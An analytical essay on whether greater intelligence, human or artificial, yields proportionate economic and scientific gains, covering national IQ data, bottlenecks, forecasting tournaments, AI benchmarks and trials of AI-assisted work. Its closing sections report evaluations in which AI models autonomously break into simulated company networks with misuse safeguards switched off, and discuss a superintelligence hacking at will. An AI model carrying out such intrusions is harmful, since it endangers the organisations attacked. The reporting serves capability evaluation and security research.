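Immigrants' wages fit Jones's account. Among Asian immigrants to the United States, average wages differ by 20 to 30 percent between countries of origin, far less than incomes in those countries do. So most of the income gap between countries seems to come from where people work rather than from their own skills. But we would see the same pattern whether the advantage of working in America came from intelligent neighbours, good courts, plentiful machinery or anything else about the country.

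Part of the paradox, the stronger correlation between countries than between individuals, could also be a statistical illusion created by averaging. Kling points out in *Great Minds and Hive Minds* that one person's income depends heavily on luck, but luck mostly cancels out across a million people, so average IQ and average income can correlate strongly even if intelligence has only a small effect. Averaging doesn't explain why each IQ point goes with six times as much income between countries as between individuals, because cancelling out luck leaves the gain per point the same.

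The larger gain per point could instead come from confounding. Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko found a similar gap in 2000 using international school tests rather than IQ, and Jones quotes their view that the comparisons between countries "appear to overstate the causal impact" of the scores. They estimated that a country with scores one standard deviation higher (measured across countries) would grow about one percentage point faster each year. Over 40 years, that would make it nearly 50% richer than an otherwise similar country.

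Hanushek has since made a stronger case for causation with Ludger Woessmann. They prefer test scores to years of schooling because an average student in Ghana or Peru learns less in a year than one in Finland or Korea, as they note in *Education knowledge capital and economic growth* (2020). IZA World of Labor's *For long-term economic development, only skills matter* describes how they combined 12 rounds of mathematics and science tests into one score for each of 50 countries. By their estimate, these scores account for about three-quarters of the differences in growth between 1960 and 2000, while years of schooling account for only a quarter.

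Hanushek and Woessmann (2009), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, offer three further pieces of evidence that skills cause growth:

- Features of school systems that raise scores also go with faster growth.
- Immigrants to the United States from high-scoring countries earn more if they went to school at home, compared with people from the same country who went to school in America.
- Countries whose scores improved also tended to grow faster than before.

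The immigrant comparison is the most convincing of these, but it concerns individual earnings, so it can't show that skills also benefit other people. The first of these relies on the exclusion condition, which may not hold because a government that runs good schools may also run good courts and ports.

### Objections to the national comparisons

Causation can also run from wealth to test scores, because rich countries can afford better food, medicine and schools. Jones replies that East Asian countries already had average IQs above 100 while they were still poor, and that their scores didn't jump as they grew rich. This is evidence that wealth isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it.

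Hanushek and Woessmann's data have a related problem. The tests ran from 1965 to 2003 and the growth from 1960 to 2000. Many of the children therefore took the tests after much of the growth that their scores are supposed to explain. When Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) compared scores with growth in later years, they found a much weaker relationship. They have also questioned the theory using a survey of the skills of adults, who are the ones doing the work, according to CeiED's *Regarding the linkage between cognitive levels and GDP growth per capita*.

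There are also few countries to compare, and they aren't independent of one another. Neighbours often share a history, a religion or a legal system, and may have adopted the same policies at the same time. Suppose test scores and growth correlate at 0.60 across 50 countries. If each country is an independent case, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75. If the countries amount to only ten independent cases, it runs from slightly below zero to 0.89. Jones and Joel Schneider found that the link between IQ and national income survived hundreds of regressions with different controls, but running more regressions on the same countries doesn't increase the number of independent cases.

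The most serious problem with Jones's version is the quality of the IQ data. His estimates rely on national averages that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled with two co-authors, beginning with Tatu Vanhanen in 2002. Jones acknowledged that some of the studies behind these averages tested whichever classrooms were available. Jelte Wicherts, who co-wrote a critique in 2010, told Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that the selection was unsystematic and biased towards what Lynn expected. Lynn, who called himself a scientific racist, died in 2023. Wicherts thinks an updated version of the database by one of Lynn's colleagues still has many of the same flaws.

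Bias of this kind matters more than random error. Random errors in the national averages would weaken their correlation with income. But if Lynn tended to choose low scores for poor countries, his choices would create a correlation even where none existed.

Journals have started to act, though slowly. In 2024 *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* retracted a 2010 paper on IQ and infectious disease that Jones had cited as an example of the data's use in medicine. *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (Retraction Watch, 2024) reports that the editors referred to "manifest problems in the data". *Cross-Cultural Research* retracted another paper in November 2025. Rebecca Sear, the psychologist whose complaints prompted both retractions, has listed 174 studies that use the database and has written to 18 journals, most of which ignored or dismissed her. *IQ papers of British 'race scientist'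 under review after calls for retraction* (Devlin and Pegg, 2024) reported that Elsevier was reviewing the papers by Lynn that it had published. A year later, Elsevier said that an expert assessment of the data was nearly complete.

Sear wants journals to retract every paper based on the database. *National Mean IQ Estimates* argues for a middle course between trusting all the scores and discarding them all. The link between scores and national wealth doesn't depend on Lynn's figures, because it also appears in international school tests. Countries in the top tenth on such tests are about eight times as productive as those in the bottom tenth. Without Lynn's figures, though, there is much less reason to trust any particular estimate of what an IQ point is worth.

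Even perfectly accurate national averages would not show why scores differ between countries, and they would not be evidence of genetic differences between peoples. Nutrition, disease, pollution, schooling and familiarity with tests all vary between countries and can affect scores.

### When a whole population's scores rise

Following one country over time avoids comparing different peoples. Average IQ scores in rich countries rose by two or three points a decade during the twentieth century, or about 25 points in all, a trend known as the Flynn effect. That rise would have increased income by 28 percent if each point added 1 percent, and more than quadrupled it if each point added 6 percent. American income per person actually grew about sevenfold, so either figure could be right.

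Flynn doubted that people had become much more intelligent in everyday life. He thought that modern life had given them more practice at the kind of abstract thinking that IQ tests require. Even if the gain was real, nobody knows how much of the same century's progress, including electricity, antibiotics and computers, depended on higher average intelligence.

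## Limits set by time, materials and unpredictability

To develop electricity, antibiotics and computers, people had to mine copper, grow mould and build factories as well as think, and greater intelligence would not have made the mould grow faster. In "Against intelligence", George imagined physicists who had a perfect mind to do all their analysis but still had to wait four days for a shipment of niobium from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Extra intelligence would help them less if they spent more of their time waiting.

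A commenter replied that computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. Suppose that things other than thinking take up a share *x* of the time a process needs, and that thinking becomes *s* times faster. Then:

*speed-up = 1 / (x + (1 − x)/s)*

If 20 days of a 100-day project go on waiting, *x* is 0.2. Tenfold faster thinking cuts the other 80 days to 8, so the project takes 28 days and runs 3.6 times as fast. Even instant thinking would leave the 20 days of waiting, so the ceiling is 1/*x*, or 5. (The commenter gave the ceiling as 1/(1 − *x*), which would be only 1.25.)

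| Share that is not thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5 percent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The same tenfold improvement in thinking nearly doubles the speed of the first process and multiplies the speed of the last by nine. A further tenfold improvement makes the first process only 9 percent faster but multiplies the speed of the last by more than five. So a researcher can't measure the value of intelligence in one kind of work and apply the result to another. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for shipments, which may be one reason AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics while slower fields have changed less.

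### Thinking that saves experiments

Better thinking can also reduce the waiting, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose a chemist knows that one of 1,024 ingredients is spoiling a product, and each test takes a day. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 days on average. If she instead tests a mixture of half the remaining ingredients each day, she can rule out 512 on the first day, 256 on the second, and so on, until she finds the bad ingredient on the tenth day.

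Even a cleverer chemist couldn't guarantee an answer in nine tests, because each test has two possible results, so nine can distinguish only 512 cases. Better thinking has cut the waiting time about fiftyfold and can't cut it further unless the chemist already has reason to think some ingredients are more likely than others to be the cause.

People who expect a great deal from superhuman AI think most science is still far from this kind of limit. The commenter mentioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent mind, watching a video of a falling apple, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, but didn't find it very convincing. Considering a hypothesis is also much easier than confirming it, and three frames of an apple fit Newton's theory just as well.

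Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI researchers, human or artificial, could respond to a shortage of data by looking for learning methods that need fewer examples. Current AI systems need far more examples than a person does to learn a job, so humans are evidence that such methods exist. Forethought still expects the shortage to slow progress. When an AI invents a new technique, for instance, the next system won't have millions of human explanations of it to learn from.

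### More scientists and slower progress

George thought history already provided a test of adding intelligence to science. By his estimate, scientists in the early twentieth century came from a pool of a few hundred thousand fairly rich European and American men, while today they can come from billions of people. Even after allowing for poverty and discrimination, he estimated that the pool had grown a hundredfold. Yet he saw relative stagnation in physics over the previous 70 years, with most of the exceptions coming from large, expensive experiments.

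There is better evidence that progress now takes more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, which they defined as the rate of progress in a field divided by the number of people working on it. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

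The decline comes partly from measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and billions by the 2010s. A modern researcher contributes many more transistors than one in 1971 did, even though the percentage is smaller. Still, George was right that the number of scientists has grown much faster than the rate of progress.

But the number of scientists is a poor proxy for their intelligence. If a country chose scientists purely by IQ and employed only the top one in 10,000 people, their average IQ would be about 159. If it then employed the top one in 100, it would have a hundred times as many scientists, but their average IQ would fall to 140, and none of the new ones would have met the old standard. George's wider pool brought in brilliant people whom universities had once excluded, but much of the growth in science came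 from hiring more people within each country.

Later scientists also faced different problems. If researchers solve the easier problems first, progress can slow even while they become more capable. To measure what the extra scientists contributed, we would need to know how far a 1930s workforce would have got with today's problems. A hundred scientists may also duplicate one another's work or spend their time coordinating, while a single better scientist would do neither. We can therefore learn something from history about the value of adding researchers, but very little about the value of making each of them more intelligent.

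### Marginal returns and possible ceilings

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) talking about the marginal returns to intelligence, much as economists talk about the returns to labour or land. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots are of little use once it has run out of planes. He listed several things that could limit the usefulness of more intelligence in the same way: the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and human reluctance, and the laws of physics.

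Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits over time, for example by making it possible to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. He guessed that AI could make biology progress about ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of discoveries into 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, even instant thinking couldn't produce a tenfold speedup if more than a tenth of the time went on anything else. Growing cells and waiting for animals to age probably take more than that already, so his forecast depends on AI reducing the time spent waiting as well as the time spent thinking.

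In March 2026, Chollet suggested that intelligence, by which he means learning efficiency, may have an upper limit. Improving it would be like making a ball rounder, where further changes hardly matter beyond some point. He thinks that clever humans are not quite at that point, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and memory. But people can get much of the same benefit from computers and written notes.

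Some ceilings of this kind exist. Someone who sees a bent coin land heads 60 times in 100 tosses can estimate its chance of heads at 60 percent, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A genius with no other information can do no better, and halving the error would take 400 tosses in total. This example doesn't show whether people are close to the ceiling on problems that matter. Chollet conjectured about that but did not measure it.

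The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar, testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that many important tasks have a high irreducible error, error that remains however good the forecaster is, because the events are partly random. They think trained people are already close to that limit in forecasting world events. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly those who work in teams and use simple software.

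The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, shows how small the remaining room can be. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, then:

*expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²*

The first term is the irreducible error. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and has an expected score of 0.21, while someone who says 80 percent has an expected score of 0.22, so the perfect forecaster's extra skill improves the expected score by only 0.01. But the "true" probability depends on what the forecasters can know. Someone with a better poll might be able to put the candidate's chance at 95 percent, and the irreducible error would then fall to about 0.05.

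### How the forecasting prediction has held up

The forecasting website Metaculus has run the most direct tests. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 questions on topics including petrol prices, Tesla deliveries and politics. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus had chosen the ten bots by their results on other questions, so they weren't selected for being lucky on these.

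It scored each yes-or-no question by how much probability each team gave to what actually happened:

*score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)*

A score of −20 means, for instance, that the bots gave the true outcome 49 percent when the professionals gave it 60. These are the average scores, including those for the summer tournament from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

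| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. So the bots have caught up with a team of trained humans but haven't overtaken it, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The professionals still did better as individuals in the summer, when they took the top four places.

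In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them.

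Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also suggests that some AI systems mostly copy the market. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every forecaster on the test with those prices and found that none had beaten them after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about 25 out of 500 forecasters who were exactly as good as the market would pass an ordinary significance test by luck.

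Some people say they have beaten the market with AI. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a company founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. If AI can do that reliably, market prices are well short of the limit of what can be predicted. But many people now trade with AI, and those who lose money are less likely to talk about it.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. With Alaska still too close to call, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket had 0.101. The superforecasters would stay ahead whoever won Alaska. This suggests that the market had not reached the limit, but 16 races is a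 very small sample. About two-fifths of the gap came from Iowa alone, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52 percent chance and Polymarket 43 percent. The comparison didn't include an AI system.

Greater intelligence may add little to election forecasts because everyone uses the same information. In *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026), several political scientists said that prediction markets largely reflect the polls. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), all ten chatbots predicted a Democratic Senate when they could read polls and betting odds, but six predicted a Republican one without the polls. The test was informal, but its results are consistent with the chatbots relying heavily on the polls.

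More formal tests also suggest that information matters. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave AI models 3,000 prediction-market questions without letting them search for anything. On recent events, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, not much better than the 0.216 earned by always giving the rate at which such events happen. The newer versions did no better than the older ones. In the spring tournament, where bots could search the news, Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. Extra reasoning may help mainly when a model has relevant information to work with.

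The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still thinks that AI generally has worse judgement than people, but says it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For example, an AI read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. A person could have done that too, but few forecasters would have had the time.

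The prediction has held as of December 2026, but it would also have seemed correct in 2025, when the bots were too far behind for the limit to matter much. The next few tournaments will be a better test. If humans are near the limit, the bots should stay roughly level with them. A clear lead for the bots would show that some of the error that looked irreducible came from human limitations.

### Hurricanes and drug trials

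Weather forecasts have already improved past an apparent limit. In 2018, Christopher Landsea and John Cangialosi of the US National Hurricane Center noticed that forecasts of hurricanes' paths had almost stopped improving after decades of progress, and asked whether the forecasts had reached the limits of predictability. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that a Google DeepMind model now makes three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. According to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the model's forecasts of storms' paths that season, up to early September, were more accurate than the centre's official ones, by up to 30 percent at five days.

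Hurricanes had not become more predictable, so part of the earlier forecast error must have come from the older methods. This should make us cautious about assuming that human experts are near the limit in other fields. But the DeepMind model is a specialized system trained on weather records, so its success is evidence for the value of using data better rather than the value of general intelligence.

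There is still a limit to how far ahead a weather forecast can be useful, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow. If these errors double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as accurately would extend a useful forecast by less than a week, and another tenfold improvement would add only the same amount again.

Drug development is slow partly because drugs have to be tested in people. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that its final-stage trial had begun that September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Doctors have to wait to see how the drug affects patients' lungs, and cleverer doctors would have to wait just as long.

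Better thinking could still shorten some trials by producing better drugs. If a drug works twice as well, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect the benefit, and recruiting 200 people is much faster than recruiting 800. But if the disease develops over a year, researchers still have to follow the last enrolled patient for a year, and rare side effects may not appear among so few people.

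### Strong AI and modest productivity growth

The economist Noah Smith pointed out in 2026 that AI had become better than people at a wide range of mental tasks, yet most people were living much as before. Productivity was growing fairly well, but not spectacularly. In the interview *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he says that if people expected the economy to grow by 20 percent a year, they would want to borrow against their future wealth, which would push real interest rates up sharply. Rates haven't risen that way, and Smith thinks investors expect significant growth, but nothing like 20 percent.

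He blames land-use restrictions, a shortage of energy, and an effect that the economist William Baumol described. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a larger share of their money on things that haven't improved, such as haircuts. The slow industries then hold back average productivity growth. Amdahl's law uses the same arithmetic. If AI doubles the speed of a tenth of all the work in an economy, total output rises by only about 5 percent. If it makes that tenth instant, output rises by 11 percent.

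Chollet's ceiling could also explain these facts. The machines may be more intelligent than people, but extra intelligence may no longer be worth much. Or companies may simply need more time. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings around them. AI may also still fail at one step in many jobs, so a person has to stay and do it. Each of these explanations predicts strong AI and modest growth, so we can't tell from the national figures which is right.

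Economists couldn't measure the value of intelligence from an AI boom either, because they wouldn't know how much of the growth came from intelligence. Smith thinks AI could greatly raise productivity without being much more intelligent than a person, because companies can run as many copies as they have computers for, and because AI can take in far more data than anyone could read.

A large company could learn more by giving a random half of its teams a more capable AI model and, separately, letting a random half of all the teams skip the usual wait for approvals and equipment. If the better model helped only the teams that didn't have to wait, then waiting was what kept the others from benefiting. If it helped neither group, the extra capability was worth little in that kind of work, at least until the teams had learned to use it.

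## AI systems as test subjects

A company that gave half its teams a better AI model would learn what the model was worth to people. Researchers can also compare two models on the same job without involving people. They can reset a computer to exactly the same state, give the task to a different model and see what changes. This avoids the problem of the unobserved alternative, which arises in studies of people because nobody can live the same life twice with different IQs.

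In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested several AI models on a simulated attack on a company network. The full attack took 32 steps. The institute gave the leading models the same budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and about ten attempts each. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack three times. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

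The repeated attempts matter because a model's output is partly random, so one good result may be luck. But ten attempts on one network measure only how well the model attacks that network. Similarly, a doctor who tried a drug ten times on the same patient would learn little about how well it works for other people. To learn what a better model is worth in general, a researcher needs many attempts at many different tasks.

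### What else differs between two models

Replacing one model with another changes more than its intelligence. The newer model has usually learned from different data and practised different tasks, and it may have seen the test. The gap between their results therefore has several parts:

*observed gap = effect of general ability + effect of extra practice + effect of having seen the test*

The easiest part of a score gain to estimate is the part that comes from training on the test questions. Suppose an older model answers 50 percent of the questions in a public test and a newer one answers 80 percent. A researcher then writes new questions of the same difficulty and keeps them secret, and the models score 48 and 65 percent on them. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 17, so about 13 points of the original gap came from the newer model having been trained on the public questions or close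 copies of them.

The remaining 17 points could still come from practice. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at whatever they get to practise, rather than by accumulating a single general ability. At one company he cites, an engineer spends about a week building each practice task to correct one failure seen in a leading model. He also notes that language models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam before they were close to being able to work as lawyers.

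People also practise for tests, but few spend years preparing for an IQ test, and a psychologist can find out roughly what a child has studied. Outsiders rarely know what a company's model was trained on, so they can't be sure that any task is new to it.

One useful test is to compare a model with itself. Metaculus did this in a forecasting tournament, using pairs of bots that had the same training and differed only in how much reasoning the model did. However, this measures the value of thinking for longer, which isn't quite the value of being more intelligent. A developer could get closer by training a small model and a large one on identical data and giving both the same work. That would resemble adding ten IQ points to a child and changing nothing else.

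### Putting many tests on one scale

AI models improve so quickly that no single test can compare them over many years. Early models all score near zero on a hard test, and later models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines scores from 41 tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

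*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

The slope, *a*, measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes the test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *a* is 1, a model scores 73 percent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 percent when it is two units above, and 27 percent when it is one unit below.

The formula makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A scores 73 percent on an easy test and model B scores 27 percent on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. A third model took both, scoring 88 percent on the easy test and 50 percent on the hard one, so the hard test must be two units harder. A is one unit above the easy test and B is one unit below the hard one, so A and B are at the same level.

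Ho's group fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The data don't determine where the scale starts or how big a unit is, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A single number summarises AI models' test scores fairly well. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 tests and found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests. In a separate analysis, one component accounted for about half the variance in scores, much as *g* does among people. But Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations, just as age makes foot size correlate with reading ability among children.

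Epoch AI's analysis also found a smaller second component, which mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models did well at operating software over many steps, but less well at interpreting images and perhaps at advanced mathematics. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the main component. One underlying ability may improve all the scores, or the scores may rise together because developers work separately on many unrelated abilities that customers want.

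Spearman and Thomson had a similar disagreement about people. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. If that explanation is right, a model that gains ten points on the index may be no better at a job nobody trained it for.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the gaps between models on Epoch's index depend on its formula. Epoch assumes that scores on every test rise along an S-shaped curve that varies only in position and steepness. Other curves can fit the data just as well, and they would leave the models in much the same order but change the distances between them.

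The distances between index scores matter when asking whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long a person would take. At that rate, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would mean four doublings, or tasks about 16 times as long. If a company's profits rose in proportion to the length of tasks its models could complete, each extra hour of task length would add the same profit, while each extra index point would add more than the last.

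Epoch also favours tests of economically valuable skills, so the index already partly measures usefulness. Tests that try to measure intelligence itself avoid this circularity but may be worse at predicting usefulness. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles, did not always give the answers people preferred. It recommends measuring a model's average performance across a broad range of tasks instead. Researchers would then have to choose the tasks and their weights, as Legg and Hutter did.

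### Simulated shops and freelance work

Some researchers have tried to measure results in money. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model $500 to run a simulated vending machine business, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, but sold nothing in its worst run. A person who tried once finished with $844.

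GPT-4o finished with about $340 on average and GPT-4o mini with about $580, although Ho's group rated GPT-4o slightly more capable. Each model had only five runs and the results were erratic, so the difference could be luck. It could also mean that in a long task, a small advantage in general capability matters less than avoiding one disastrous misunderstanding.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real work instead of a simulation, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them. Models have improved a great deal since, so this result doesn't show what they can do now. The test was also a poor measure of what extra capability was worth at the time, because all the agents scored so close to zero that they were hard to tell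 apart.

### Trials of people working with AI

Randomised trials can measure what AI adds to a person's work. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software and had them list 246 tasks they needed to do. METR then chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

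METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
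| Follow-up, new developers | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

METR thinks the follow-up probably underestimates how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

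By holding tasks back, METR's participants removed some of the most informative cases from the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI would save 80 percent of the time on four of them and 10 percent on the other six. The average saving would be 38 percent, but if she keeps the first four out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10 percent.

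The change between the trials can't be credited to more intelligent models either, because the second trial had different developers, tasks and pay, and the software built around the models had changed too. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or trials in which it sets the tasks. A trial could also randomly assign developers a weaker or a stronger model without telling them which. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the difference in results would measure the value of a better model rather than the value of having one at all.

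An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A random half could consult a business adviser based on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15 percent better with it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

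The same adviser helped some owners and harmed others. The researchers sorted the owners by past results rather than intelligence, so the more successful group may have had more money to act on good suggestions or more experience in spotting bad ones. GPT-4 is also far less capable than current models, and a better adviser might give struggling owners fewer harmful ideas.

### Proofs and break-ins

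George argued in 2019 that nobody could test a superhuman AI. Old data would work only for tasks whose answers people already knew. Simulations would be too crude for anything complicated. Testing an AI in the real world would take resources that nobody would provide without proof that the AI was worth them, especially if millions of candidates had to be tested to find a brilliant one.

He overlooked problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A proof may take decades to discover, but a simple program can check each step once someone has written the proof in a formal language. The checker doesn't need to be as intelligent as whoever found the proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which the LessWrong user djbinder published in December 2026, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months,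 during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

Such a jump is hard to explain without AI. The AI systems did not mainly search for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving something true. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Mathematics is therefore a large exception to George's 2021 view that intelligence helps little outside games, although, like chess, it has fixed rules and doesn't depend on physical materials.

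The number of problems a model solves doesn't measure the effect of intelligence alone, because a company can run thousands of copies of the model day and night. Researchers could separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of computing by giving a 2025 model the same problems and the same amount of computing. The 2025 model couldn't have memorised the solutions, because its training ended before anyone had published them.

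AISI has made almost the same kind of comparison in network security. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger protections than the one AISI used in the spring, and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in every attempt. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and another successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, 12 successes in a row would have had less than a 5 percent chance.

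Simulation works better here than George expected because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one, whereas a simulated cancer patient can't copy a real patient's biology that exactly.

The change from never to always makes the two generations look further apart than they do elsewhere. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a range of other problems, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

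| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges on real systems | 14 percent | 63 percent |
| Medium challenges | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Hard challenges | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| "Elite" challenges | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-step attack scenarios | 27 percent | 59 percent |

Both sets of results can be right. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete the attack in about 1 percent of tries, while one that does so 99 percent of the time will complete it in 82 percent. A modest improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into likely success. Further improvement would add little on the same network, and on the elite challenges even the better model gained nothing. The value of extra capability depends heavily on how close the task is to what the model can already do.

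In the comments on his 2021 essay, George replied to a reader who suggested that a superintelligence could hack into whatever it liked. He said that companies' ordinary precautions, such as limiting how often an outside computer can make requests, already made many attacks too expensive, and that equally capable defences would exist by the time a superintelligence did. He thought that intelligence works in contests against other intelligence, and that those contests favour whoever is already in power.

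The test counts against the first part of his reply. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the test doesn't settle the second part, because no security team was watching the network. A defender with an equally good model might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start.

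A fairer test of George's argument would vary the defender as well as the attacker. AISI could use a weaker and a stronger model in all four attacker-defender pairings on the same network, and see whether the attacker's success depended on its own capability or only on its lead over the defender. If a strong attacker did no better against a strong defender than a weak attacker did against a weak one, the gain would be positional, as it is when all the job applicants gain ten IQ points.

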